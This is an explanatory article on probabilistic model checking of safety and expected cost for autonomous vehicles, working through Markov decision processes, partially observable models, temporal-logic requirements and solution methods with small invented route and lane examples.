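# Probabilistic model checking of safety and expected cost for autonomous agents with partial information

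## How a vehicle among uncertain hazards is modelled

Probabilistic model checking is a family of techniques that use a mathematical model of a partly random system to calculate how likely the system is to meet a stated requirement and how much time or energy it will use on average. Computer scientists began developing it in the 1980s, mainly to verify randomised algorithms, and have since applied it to communication networks, pacemakers and robots. It suits self-driving vehicles because people and unmapped obstacles get in their way, and their sensors and motors are unreliable. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) gives these as the reasons why a model of a robot needs probabilities.

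### Every run of the model

Probabilistic model checking extends plain model checking, which has no probabilities. In plain model checking, an engineer describes a design, such as a circuit or protocol, as a finite set of states with arrows for the possible steps between them, and writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens next, eventually or always. A program then searches the states exhaustively. If the requirement fails, most such programs print a counterexample, a run of the design that violates it. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France arrived at the idea independently in the early 1980s. Their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), contrasts it with the older practice of proving programs correct by hand, which worked for small programs but did not scale to large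 ones. Large systems are also difficult for model checking, because n components with m states each may have m to the power n joint states. Ten other cars with 20 possible positions each already make about ten trillion combinations.

Almost any realistic model of a vehicle in traffic contains some run that ends in a crash, so the engineer needs to know how probable such runs are, not just whether one exists. Probabilistic model checking therefore attaches probabilities to the steps of the model. A program can then test whether the probability of meeting the requirement is above a threshold, or compute that probability to a guaranteed precision. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains both options in a tutorial on Storm, which is one of the established programs for this purpose, along with PRISM.

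Simulation can estimate the same probability by drawing runs at random and counting how they end, but it can miss crashes. If a route ends in a crash one time in ten, twenty simulated trips will show no crash with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. More trips reduce the error, but the estimate still depends on which runs were drawn. A model checker accounts for all runs, including rare ones, usually by solving equations that link the states.

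Statistical model checking uses simulation and gives statistical guarantees on the results. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that it works particularly well for systems without choices and for requirements with a time limit. A vehicle that picks its own route has choices, so a modeller must decide what it will do at each fork before simulating it.

"All runs" means all runs of the model. If the model assumes that a route ends in a crash one time in ten, but the true rate is one in five, the computed result will be wrong even if the arithmetic is exact.

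### Chance and choice

The simplest model with probabilities is a **Markov chain**. It consists of a finite set of states, a probability for each possible starting state and, for every state, probabilities of moving to each next state, which add up to 1. The next state depends only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. The modeller decides what a state contains, so it can include relevant history. For example, if a low battery makes a breakdown more likely, the modeller includes the battery level in the state, which increases the number of states.

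For a Markov chain, *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) takes the set of all infinite runs that share a given beginning and gives it the probability of the first state multiplied by the probabilities of the steps in that beginning. Standard probability theory extends these products to larger sets, such as the set of all runs that ever reach the goal. The probability of that set is the chain's "probability of reaching the goal".

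A **Markov decision process (MDP)** adds a choice of actions to a Markov chain. The model dates back to operations research in the 1950s. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it as a finite set of states with an initial state, a finite set of actions and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states. Every state must have at least one available action. In their example, a robot crosses a grid of six cells. From one cell it can head east or southeast, and if it heads east, it moves there with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. The modeller can also give each action a cost of zero or more, and these costs add up along a run. Papers in the field mostly call these numbers "rewards", even when they represent fuel.

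The 0.6 is a matter of chance, but the robot chooses whether to head east or southeast, and the model gives that choice no probability. The literature calls this kind of choice nondeterminism, and the distinction between it and chance is older than the interest in robots. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis take it from Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985). Chance determines the next step in "randomizing" states, and a scheduler chooses it in "nondeterministic" ones. They studied programs that run concurrently, where the scheduler decides which program takes the next turn. The programmer does not control the scheduler, so a program counted as correct only if it met its specification with probability 1 under every possible scheduler.

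In a vehicle model, the vehicle usually makes the choices, and the engineer looks for good ones. The same mathematics supports both verification, which checks that a requirement holds for every possible choice, and synthesis, which finds choices that make it hold.

A **strategy** (often called a "policy" in the literature) is a rule that settles all the choices in an MDP. It takes the states and actions so far and returns either an action or a probability distribution over the available actions. A deterministic strategy always returns a single action, while a randomised one may choose among actions at random. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, whereas a finite-memory strategy also depends on which of finitely many modes it is in. Fixing a strategy removes all choice from the MDP and leaves a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability.

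### The two-route example

The following example is invented and small enough to work through by hand. A vehicle can take either of two routes from a start to a goal.

| Action at the start | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | goal with probability 0.9, crash with probability 0.1 |
| Long | 5 per attempt | goal with probability 0.75, back at the start with probability 0.25 |

The MDP for this example has three states: start, goal and crash. The goal and crash states each need an action, so each has one that leaves the state unchanged and has zero cost.

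Under the strategy "try Long once, and if that fails take Short", the run in which Long fails and Short then crashes has probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 and costs 7. This strategy has memory because it takes different actions on two visits to the same state. A memoryless vehicle that always takes Long fails once and then succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, at a cost of 10.

Now let the vehicle toss a fair coin each time it stands at the start. Write p for its probability of reaching the goal. Then

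p = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.75 + 0.25 × p)

The p on the right accounts for trips that return to the start and begin again, so the equation covers runs with any number of failed attempts. Solving it gives p = 0.825/0.875, or about 0.943. The expected cost c until the trip ends, at the goal or in a crash, satisfies a similar equation, c = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (5 + 0.25 × c), which gives c = 4.

These two figures describe only one way of driving, in which the vehicle chooses by tossing a coin. A modeller who built the coin toss into the model as chance could not use that model to find out how well the vehicle could do by choosing deliberately. For this practical reason, modellers leave choices without probabilities.

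The example also assumes that every attempt at Long succeeds with probability 0.75, however many have failed before. If a failed attempt were evidence of a road closure that the vehicle cannot see, the attempts would not be independent, and the three-state model would overestimate the chance that a second try succeeds.

### Hazards the vehicle cannot see

In an MDP, the agent chooses its actions knowing the current state. A real vehicle has only sensor readings, and two different situations may produce the same reading. A **partially observable MDP (POMDP)** is an MDP in which each state has an observation, several states may share the same one, and the agent receives only the observation. States that share an observation must offer the same actions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in their 2022 survey that the agent can see which actions are available, so different sets of actions would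 let it tell the states apart.

A strategy for the POMDP must respond in the same way to any two runs with the same actions and observations, even if the underlying states differ. An agent can therefore follow the strategy "take whichever lane is free" only if it can see the lanes.

Control theorists and operations researchers studied such models long before researchers in model checking did. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* traces them to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). An early example, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, was maintaining a machine whose internal condition the operator can judge only from its output. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra applied techniques from operations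 research to such problems in artificial intelligence.

How much a hidden state raises the expected cost depends on the problem. In *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*, Norman, Parker and Zou work through an older puzzle in which a robot wakes up at a random place in a maze of 11 locations and sees only the walls around it. Three of the locations look identical, with walls to the east and west. In any of these, the robot's best move is north, because the walls at the next location show which of the three it started from. If it started from the middle one, this move takes it away from the target, which lies to the south, and it goes north only because it does not know where it is. With the best strategy, the robot needs 4.3 moves on average, compared with 3.9 if it could see its location.

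A hidden state can also lower the probability of success. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which players throw a die to gather fruit before a raven reaches the orchard, and sometimes choose which fruit to pick. In one variant, a thief takes some of the fruit at random before play begins. Players who could see how much fruit was left on each tree would win with probability at most 0.6657, while players who know only which kinds remain win with probability 0.6599. The gap is small because the players have few real choices, but it can be much wider when the road ahead is blocked and a wrong choice can cause a crash.

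### The two-lane example

In the second invented example, the vehicle faces two lanes, left and right. A stationary obstruction blocks one of them, with probability 0.5 for each lane. The vehicle has three actions: look, cross on the left, and cross on the right. Looking costs 1 and returns a reading of which lane is blocked, which is correct with probability 0.9, independently each time. Crossing costs 2 in either lane; it succeeds in the free lane and ends in a crash in the blocked one.

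If the vehicle could see the obstruction, it would cross in the free lane immediately, at a cost of 2 and with no risk. Because it can't, crossing immediately carries an even chance of taking the obstructed lane.

The readings here are random, while the definition of a POMDP above gives each state one fixed observation. Norman and colleagues point out that a model whose observations are random, or depend on the last action, has an equivalent with fixed observations that is only polynomially larger. For the two lanes, it is enough to store the latest reading in the state. The model then has nine states. Six combine the blocked lane (left or right) with the latest reading (none yet, "left" or "right"), and the other three are the goal, the crash and an initial state from which the obstruction is placed at random. The vehicle observes everything except the blocked lane. The sensor's errors become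 transition probabilities. If the vehicle looks while the left lane is blocked, the model moves to the state with the reading "left" with probability 0.9 and to the one with the reading "right" with probability 0.1.

### Beliefs and Bayes' rule

A vehicle that has looked once and read "left" still does not know which lane is blocked, but it has good reason to favour one answer. Its **belief** is the probability it should assign to each possible state, given its actions and observations so far. The model fully determines this probability, so it can be calculated without any guesswork by the designer.

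Suppose the belief is b, the agent takes action a, and it then receives observation o. Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′. For every state s′ that carries the observation o,

b′(s′) = [sum over all states s of b(s) × P(s, a, s′)] / Pr(o)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and Pr(o) is the sum of the numerators over all states that carry o, which is the probability, before the step, of observing o. The rule uses the old belief to compute the probability of each state after the action, sets it to 0 for states that carry a different observation, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

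For the two lanes the rule becomes very short. Let b be the belief that the left lane is blocked. After the reading "left" the new belief is

b′ = 0.9 × b / (0.9 × b + 0.1 × (1 − b))

Initially b = 0.5, so one reading of "left" raises b to 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. A second "left" reading raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988.

Counting trips gives the same result. If the left lane is blocked on 500 of 1,000 trips, the first reading is "left" on 450 of those 500 and, by mistake, on 50 of the other 500. The left lane is therefore blocked on 450 of the 500 trips with that reading. The second reading is also "left" on 405 of those 450 trips and on 5 of the other 50. The left lane is therefore blocked on 405 of the 410 trips with two "left" readings, a probability of 0.988.

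If the second reading is "right" instead, the belief returns to exactly 0.5, and the vehicle has accumulated a cost of 2. In general, the belief that the left lane is blocked depends only on d, the number of "left" readings minus the number of "right" readings, and equals 9^d/(9^d + 1). For d = 3, it is about 0.9986. The belief is below 1 for every d, so no number of readings makes the crossing certain to be safe.

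The order of the readings does not matter, which is one case of a more general result. Norman and colleagues state that a POMDP has the same optimal probabilities and expected costs as a fully observable model whose states are the beliefs, so an agent that acts on its belief alone can do as well as one that keeps the entire history. However, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the methods for hidden hazards have to handle this.

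The rise in belief from 0.9 to 0.988 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the obstruction stays where it is, so earlier readings remain informative. If its position were redrawn at random after every look, the belief would return to 0.5 each time. The second is that the sensor's errors are independent. If dirt on the lens caused a wrong first reading, it would cause the same wrong reading at the second look, so the second reading would add no information and the correct belief would still be 0.9. A vehicle that assumed independence would then cross with a crash risk of one in ten while computing a risk of one in 82. Real sensors often repeat errors in this way, so independence is the assumption to examine first in a model of this kind.

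Both examples involve a trade-off between safety and cost. The Short route costs less but leads to a crash one time in ten, while the Long route never leads to a crash but may take several attempts. In the two-lane example, crossing after a single look costs 3 and succeeds with probability 0.9. Waiting for a lead of two readings raises the probability to 0.988 but costs at least 4. For either kind of model, an engineer will want to know the maximum probability of arriving safely and the minimum cost of arriving.

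## Writing safety and cost requirements in temporal logic

The

 phrase "the minimum cost of arriving" is ambiguous because it leaves open how to count trips that end in a crash. In the two-route example, one way of counting gives a cost of 2 and favours the Short route, while another gives 20/3 and favours the Long one. Engineers therefore write requirements in temporal logic, where every formula has an exact meaning for every run of the model. They can still write a formula that doesn't mean what they intended, and there are several ways to do this even in the two small examples.

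### From "always" and "eventually" to probabilities

Until the late 1970s, theories of program correctness mostly dealt with programs that compute a result and stop. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, wanted to cover programs that should keep running, such as operating systems. He used two operators, G for "always from now on" and F for "now or at some later time", to state two kinds of property. Invariance means that a property holds throughout a run, such as two programs never using the same resource at once. Eventuality means that one situation always leads to another, such as every request eventually getting a response. His framework applied to any system that changes in discrete steps, and he mentioned robot-driving programs as one case.

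Pnueli set aside quantities, such as whether a response takes 10 milliseconds or 10 seconds, and more complicated orderings, such as a rule that whoever asks first gets served first. *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) recounts that later logics added operators for "next", "until" and "since". The first-come, first-served rule is easy to write with "until": if A asks first, B gets nothing until A has been served. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which grew out of Pnueli's work, uses "next" and "until" as its basic operators.

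An LTL formula is either true or false of a given run. Early work on probabilistic programs, such as Vardi's, tested only whether a formula held with probability 1. Around 1990, Hansson and Jonsson introduced probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which replaces the phrases "for all runs" and "for some run" in an existing logic, CTL, with thresholds such as "with probability at least 0.99". Their models were Markov chains. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic and nondeterministic systems*, extended the logic to systems with both chance and choice, and gave algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the size of the system. PRISM's property language combines PCTL with LTL and adds operators for expected cost.

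### Formulas about a single run

In all these logics, states have labels such as "goal" and "crash", and a formula describes how the labels follow one another along a run. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

| Formula | Name | Holds for a run if |
|---|---|---|
| X a | next | the second state has label a |
| a U b | until | some state has label b, and all states before it have label a |
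| F a | eventually | some state has label a |
| G a | always | all states have label a |
| a U≤k b | bounded until | a U b holds, with b appearing within k steps |
| F≤k a | bounded eventually | a appears within k steps |
| G≤k a | bounded always | all states up to step k have label a |

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other temporal operators. F a is short for "true U a", where "true" holds in every state, and G a is short for ¬F ¬a, which means that every state in the run has the label a. The first state of the run counts too, so F goal holds for a vehicle that starts at the goal.

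A step is one action, regardless of its duration or cost. One attempt at the Long route is a single step, even though it costs 5. To set a limit in minutes, an engineer must therefore either give all actions the same duration or record the elapsed time in the state.

### Probabilities and costs

The P operator turns a formula about runs into a requirement on the model. For example, P≥0.95[F goal] means that the probability of eventually reaching the goal is at least 0.95. PCTL also allows one P operator inside another. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. Whenever the system is out of operation, it must almost surely reach a state from which the probability of running for the next 100 time units is greater than 0.99.

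PRISM's language also has queries that return a number. The most important one for a vehicle is

Pmax=?[¬hazard U goal]

The safe reachability probability is the maximum probability, over all strategies, of reaching a goal state without first entering a hazard state. In the two-route example, the only hazard is a crash, so this probability is written Pmax=?[¬crash U goal]. Its value is 1 because a vehicle that always takes Long never crashes, and the probability that its first n attempts all fail is 0.25^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

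Two similar formulas do not express the same requirement. F goal omits the hazard, so it also holds for a vehicle that drives through a flooded street and reaches the goal. This makes no difference in the two-route example, because no run continues after a crash. G ¬crash does not require reaching the goal, so in the two-lane example, a vehicle that keeps looking and never crosses satisfies it with probability 1, while its costs grow without limit.

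A step limit can change both the maximum probability and the best strategy. With one step allowed, Pmax=?[¬crash U≤1 goal] is 0.9, because Short succeeds with probability 0.9 and one attempt at Long succeeds with probability 0.75. With two steps, the best plan is to try Long and, if that fails, take Short, which gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.975. With three steps, the best plan is to try Long up to twice before taking Short, which gives 0.99375. Under any step limit, the vehicle takes Short, the dangerous route, on its last step, because a crash counts no worse than arriving late. The strategy also needs memory, since the vehicle must know how many steps remain.

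The R operator does for costs what P does for probabilities. It takes one of three forms, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues write as follows:

- R[I=k] is the expected value of some quantity at step k, such as the battery level after ten steps.
- R[C≤k] is the expected cost that builds up over the first k steps.
- R[F goal] is the expected cost that builds up before the run first reaches a goal state.

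Rmin=?[F goal] is the minimum expected cost, over all strategies, of reaching a goal state. A model can have several kinds of cost, and the formula specifies which one it uses. If every action costs 1, the result is the minimum expected number of steps. If each visit to a hazard state costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, R≤1.5[C≤20] means that the robot visits hazards at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps. Such an average gives little information about how many runs are safe, since 0.1 visits per run could mean one visit in every tenth run or ten visits in every hundredth.

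### Every strategy or some strategy

On an MDP, the requirement P≥0.95[¬crash U goal] can be used for verification, which checks whether every strategy meets it, or for synthesis, which checks whether some strategy does. In both cases, the model checker computes an optimal probability and compares it with the threshold.

| Requirement | Every strategy meets it if | Some strategy meets it if |
|---|---|---|
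| P≥p[…] | the minimum probability is at least p | the maximum probability is at least p |
| P≤p[…] | the maximum probability is at most p | the minimum probability is at most p |
| R≥q[…] | the minimum cost is at least q | the maximum cost is at least q |
| R≤q[…] | the maximum cost is at most q | the minimum cost is at most q |

Verification uses the worst case over all strategies, because if the least successful strategy succeeds with probability at least p, then every strategy does. Synthesis uses the best case.

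In the two-route example, the lowest probability of a safe arrival is 0.9, for a vehicle that takes Short at once, and the highest is 1. So P≥0.95[¬crash U goal] is false as a verification question but true as a synthesis question. PCTL gives threshold formulas the verification meaning when it is applied to MDPs, so a model checker will return "false" here, even though the vehicle can arrive safely at least 95 per cent of the time by always taking Long. Forejt and colleagues explain how to express the synthesis meaning in PCTL. The formula P<0.95[¬crash U goal] is true when every strategy stays below 0.95, so its negation, ¬P<0.95[¬crash U goal], is true exactly when some strategy reaches at least 0.95.

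Whether synthesis or verification is appropriate depends on what the choices represent. If they are decisions by the vehicle that the engineer can program, synthesis is the natural task. If they represent things the engineer does not control or has not settled, such as the behaviour of other road users or an undecided part of the design, verification gives a guarantee that holds however these turn out.

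An MDP does not distinguish between choices the agent controls and choices it doesn't. If a model leaves both the vehicle's route and a pedestrian's movements open, the maximum probability of a safe arrival assumes that the pedestrian moves in whatever way helps the vehicle most. The minimum assumes that the vehicle itself drives as badly as possible. Neither gives the probability that a well-driven vehicle arrives safely when the pedestrian is uncooperative. Kwiatkowska and colleagues instead use stochastic games, in which each choice belongs to a named player and a formula specifies which players are working towards the requirement. One of their formulas states that a human operator can bring a robot to its target without a crash with probability at least 0.6, whatever the robot does.

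### Infinite costs and cheap crashes

For R[F goal], every run needs a cost, including runs that never reach the goal. The standard convention, used in the definitions of both Norman and colleagues and Forejt and colleagues, gives such runs an infinite cost. A strategy with any chance of never reaching the goal therefore has an infinite expected cost.

In the two-route example, any strategy that might take Short might crash, so its expected cost of reaching the goal is infinite. Only always taking Long gives a finite expected cost c, which satisfies c = 5 + 0.25 × c, so Rmin=?[F goal] = 20/3, or about 6.67.

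Measuring the cost until the trip ends in any way avoids giving a crash an infinite cost, but it makes a crash as good an ending as the goal. The query becomes Rmin=?[F (goal or crash)], and its value is 2. The strategy that achieves this value takes Short immediately and crashes one time in ten. No further costs arise after a crash because it ends the trip. Adding up all costs for ever would give the same answer, because the crash state in the model has zero cost.

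| Query | Answer | Best strategy | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pmax=?[¬crash U goal] | 1 | always Long | 0 |
| Rmin=?[F goal] | 20/3 | always Long | 0 |
| Rmin=?[F (goal or crash)] | 2 | Short | 0.1 |

The same thing happens in an example from Forejt and colleagues, in which a system can attempt a task by a safe or a risky procedure. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3, fails permanently with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the system to the start. The risky one succeeds or fails permanently with probability 0.5 each. They compute a minimum expected cost of 8 for reaching either success or failure, which the risky procedure achieves. Always using the safe procedure would raise the expected cost to 12.5 but would also raise the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.75.

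The infinite-cost convention prevents this mistake, but it is of little use when no strategy is certain to reach the goal. In the task example, every strategy might fail, so the minimum expected cost of success is infinite and the query cannot rank the two procedures. In the two-lane example, Rmin=?[F goal] is also infinite, because crossing involves some risk however often the vehicle looks, and a vehicle that never crosses never arrives. Counting a crash as an ending does not help either, because Rmin=?[F (goal or crash)] is 2, which the vehicle achieves by crossing without looking and crashing half the time. A useful query has to include both safety and cost, for example by asking for the lowest cost among strategies that arrive safely with at least a given probability.

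An infinite upper bound on expected cost can also result from the strategy a program found, so it does not prove that the target is out of reach. Norman and colleagues enlarged their maze to 14 locations and computed lower and upper bounds on the minimum expected number of moves. At the coarsest setting, the upper bound was infinite because the program's strategy was not certain to reach the target. At finer settings, the program found a strategy that needs 5.3077 moves on average.

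### Ordered and repeated tasks

Many vehicles must do more than reach one place, and LTL expresses such tasks by combining or nesting temporal operators. A delivery vehicle that must visit a depot and a customer in either order has the requirement (F depot) ∧ (F customer). If it must collect a parcel from the depot before delivering it, the requirement is F (depot ∧ F customer), meaning the vehicle eventually reaches the depot and, from there, eventually reaches the customer.

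The second formula still allows the vehicle to visit the customer before the depot, provided that it returns to the customer after visiting the depot. If an early visit would be a mistake, the engineer has to rule it out with ¬customer U (depot ∧ F customer).

Repeated tasks combine G and F:

- GF depot means that the vehicle visits the depot again and again, without end.
- FG parked means that from some moment on the vehicle stays parked.
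- G (request → F pickup) means that a pickup eventually follows every request.
- G (obstacle → X braking) means that the vehicle is braking one step after any state with an obstacle.

To satisfy such formulas, a vehicle may have to act differently on two visits to the same street, depending on what it has already done. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that for LTL formulas in general, the best strategies in an MDP are deterministic but need finite memory, whereas a memoryless strategy is enough if the goal is only to reach a target.

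Requirements with no time limit are also a poor measure of safety when a small risk recurs. Suppose a patrol vehicle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal crash on every round. It survives 1,000 rounds with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, and the probability that it patrols forever is 0. That probability is also 0 for a vehicle with a risk of 1 in a million per round, so GF depot does not distinguish the two vehicles. A requirement with a limit on the number of steps would distinguish them.

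Many tasks avoid this problem because they can be completed in a finite part of the run. Formulas for such tasks are called **co-safe**. Every run that satisfies a co-safe formula has a finite beginning that guarantees the formula holds however the run continues. The delivery formulas are co-safe, and so is ¬crash U goal. GF depot is not, because no finite number of visits guarantees another one. G ¬crash is not co-safe either, because although a single crash violates it, a crash could still follow any finite crash-free trip.

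R can also give the expected cost of satisfying a co-safe formula, counted up to the moment when the formula is certain to hold. For the ordered delivery task, that moment is the first arrival at the customer after a visit to the depot. An endless patrol has no such moment, so it has no cost of completion.

### Requirements when the state is hidden

For a POMDP, the formulas keep their meaning, except that "every strategy" and "some strategy" refer only to strategies that rely solely on what the agent can observe. In the two-lane example, this restriction makes Rmin=?[F goal] infinite, whereas it would be 2 if the vehicle could see the obstruction.

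Under partial information, there may also be no strategy that attains the maximum probability. The two-lane vehicle can bring its probability of a safe crossing arbitrarily close to 1 by looking for long enough, but it can never reach 1. Pmax=?[¬crash U goal] is still 1, because the formal definition takes the smallest number that no strategy exceeds, but no strategy satisfies P≥1[¬crash U goal]. In a finite MDP, some strategy always attains the maximum probability of reaching a target, so the synthesis column of the table above is exact. In a POMDP, a threshold equal to the optimum needs a separate check of whether any strategy attains it.

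In practice, the choice of queries is also smaller. PRISM's *Partially Observable Models*, a page of the program's manual, lists three kinds of query for POMDPs: the probability of reaching a target, the probability of reaching it while remaining in permitted states, and the expected cost of reaching it. Users can request the minimum or maximum value, or compare it with a threshold. The list doesn't include LTL formulas with nested operators, although researchers have developed methods for these, or step limits for POMDPs. To impose a step limit, an engineer can add a step counter to the state and make "goal reached before the counter runs out" the target. A counter up to k makes the model roughly k times larger. Norman and colleagues use conversions of this kind to reduce all the formulas in their logic to reaching a target.

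PRISM's current methods also require the target and the permitted states to be observable. If one state belongs to the target, every state with the same observation must belong to it too. The two-lane vehicle can tell when it has arrived or crashed, so PRISM can check ¬crash U goal. It cannot compute the probability that the vehicle ever reads "right" while the left lane is blocked, because the vehicle cannot tell a false reading from a true one.

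The requirement ¬hazard U goal can still cover hazards that a vehicle enters without noticing, such as a patch of radiation that it has no instrument to detect. The engineer can turn every hazard state into an end state with its own observation, without changing the maximum probability of meeting the requirement. A run that has entered the hazard has already failed, whatever the vehicle learns or does afterwards. A vehicle without the new observation therefore loses nothing by always acting as if it had avoided the hazard so far, because its choices matter only in that case. This change would not work for a requirement on the number of visits to the hazard, because the vehicle's actions after the first visit would still matter.

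PRISM also limits the analysis of a POMDP to a single starting state, whereas the standard methods for MDPs compute answers for all states at once.

### Requirements on what the vehicle knows

An agent's task can be to gain information. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (Xuan and Wang, 2025) describes a drone that searches a grid for a target on the ground. Its sensor responds only if the target is under the drone or next to it, and shows only the rough direction. If the target is directly to the north, the sensor reports north-east or north-west with equal probability. The drone has finished when its belief gives some cell at least a chosen probability of containing the target.

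This is difficult to express with labels on states, because the state contains the positions of the drone and the target, and neither has to change when the drone becomes confident. Xuan and Wang therefore attach the labels to beliefs. In their logic, sc-iLTL, a basic statement is true when a weighted sum of the belief's probabilities exceeds a threshold, for example "the probability that the left lane is blocked is above 0.98". Co-safe formulas combine these statements, so an engineer can require the drone to locate one target with confidence and then another. The agent can compute its belief from its actions and observations, so it can always check whether such a statement holds.

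In the two-lane example, a suitable requirement would be that within two looks the vehicle gives one lane a probability above 0.98 of being blocked. The vehicle meets this requirement when both readings agree, which raises its belief in the lane they indicate to 0.988. This happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. However, in one of every 82 cases where the readings agree, both are false and the vehicle is confident about the wrong lane, so a requirement on beliefs does not replace one on crashes. The figure of one in 82 holds only if the sensor's errors are independent.

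To find a strategy, Xuan and Wang combine the belief MDP with a small automaton that records how much of the formula has already come true, which reduces the task to reaching a target. They then explore the beliefs that the agent can reach from its initial one with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. They prove that the search converges in probability to the best strategy as the number of simulations grows without limit. A search that stops after a fixed time yields a strategy and an estimate, but no proven bounds on how far either is from the optimum.

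## Computing the answers when the agent sees its state

For an agent that sees its state, a program can compute the maximum safe reachability probability and the minimum expected cost exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the model. It first searches the model's graph for states where the answer is 0, 1 or infinite, then solves a set of equations for the rest. In practice, most programs approximate the solution, because exact methods are too slow for large models. For many years the usual approximation could stop far from the true value without warning.

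### Graph search

To compute Pmax=?[¬hazard U goal], the program first turns every hazard state into a dead end by replacing its actions with one that leaves the state unchanged. It then only has to find the maximum probability of reaching the goal. The next steps, which Forejt and colleagues describe in full, depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities.

To find the states whose maximum probability of reaching the goal is 0, the program starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds any state with an action that has some chance of leading into the set. When it can add no more, the states still outside the set cannot reach the goal under any strategy. In the two-route example, the program adds the start state but not the crash state.

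To find the states with a maximum probability of 1, the program starts with every state as a candidate and makes repeated passes. In each pass, it marks the goal and works backwards, marking a state if one of its actions leads only to candidates and may lead to a state already marked. It then removes the unmarked candidates, and stops when a pass removes none. In the two-route example, the first pass removes the crash state. In the second, Short no longer qualifies because it may lead to a crash, but Long does because it leads only to the goal or back to the start. The start therefore remains a candidate, so its maximum probability is 1, and the graph search alone answers the safety query.

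The same search finds the states where Rmin=?[F goal] is finite, which are exactly those from which some strategy reaches the goal almost surely.

### The Bellman equations

For the remaining states, the program solves the **Bellman equations**, named after Richard Bellman, who published *Dynamic Programming* in 1957. They express the value of each state through the values of its possible successors. For the maximum probability x(s) of reaching the goal from state s, the equation is

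x(s) = max over actions a of [sum over states s′ of P(s, a, s′) × x(s′)]

with x = 1 at the goal and x = 0 in states that cannot reach it. For the minimum expected cost c(s), it is

c(s) = min over actions a of [cost(s, a) + sum over states s′ of P(s, a, s′) × c(s′)]

with c = 0 at the goal and c infinite where no strategy reaches the goal almost surely. At the start of the two-route example, Short has an infinite cost, so this reduces to the earlier equation for always taking Long, with the solution c = 5/0.75 = 20/3.

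The equations contain no history, because in an MDP the past has no effect on what can happen next. If a vehicle can reach a junction by two roads, the best way to continue is the same whichever road it took. Choosing between actions at random doesn't help either, because it gives a weighted average of their values, which cannot be better than the best of them. Each query therefore has an optimal strategy that is memoryless and deterministic, and there are only finitely many such strategies.

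However, an action that attains the maximum in the equation is not always a good choice. Suppose the vehicle can only take Short or wait at the start. The maximum probability is 0.9, and at x = 0.9 both actions attain the maximum in x = max(0.9, x), but a vehicle that always waits never arrives. Forejt and colleagues avoid this error by recording a new action only when it strictly improves the value. Waiting at zero cost also gives the cost equation more than one solution. If the vehicle can take Long or wait, the equation becomes c = min(5 + 0.25 × c, c), which is true for every c from 0 to 20/3. Programs therefore remove loops with zero cost before they solve for the minimum cost.

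### Three ways to solve the equations

In the task example of Forejt and colleagues, the maximum probability of success, x, satisfies x = max(0.5, 0.3 + 0.6 × x). The first term is for the risky procedure and the second is for the safe one, which returns to the start with probability 0.6.

**Linear programming** optimises a weighted sum under linear constraints. The program finds the smallest x that satisfies both x ≥ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.3 + 0.6 × x, which is 0.75. In general, each state has a variable, each action gives an inequality, and the program minimises the sum of the variables. The method can give exact answers in polynomial time, but it does not scale to the models that engineers typically want to check.

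**Policy iteration** improves a strategy step by step. Suppose it begins with the risky procedure, whose value is 0.5. Trying the safe procedure once and then going back to the risky one would give 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the program switches to the safe procedure. Solving x = 0.3 + 0.6 × x gives 0.75 for the new strategy. Switching back to the risky procedure would lower the value, so the program stops. It must stop eventually in any model, because each new strategy is better than the last and there are finitely many strategies.

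**Value iteration** starts with 0 for every state except the goal and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. In the task example, this gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.66, 0.696 and so on. After n rounds, the value is the maximum probability of success within n attempts.

If the vehicle always takes Long, each round replaces the probability x with 0.75 + 0.25x and the cost c with 5 + 0.25c.

| Round | Probability of arrival | Expected cost |
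|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.9375 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 0.9844 | 6.5625 |
| 4 | 0.9961 | 6.6406 |
| 5 | 0.9990 | 6.6602 |
| Limit | 1 | 6.6667 |

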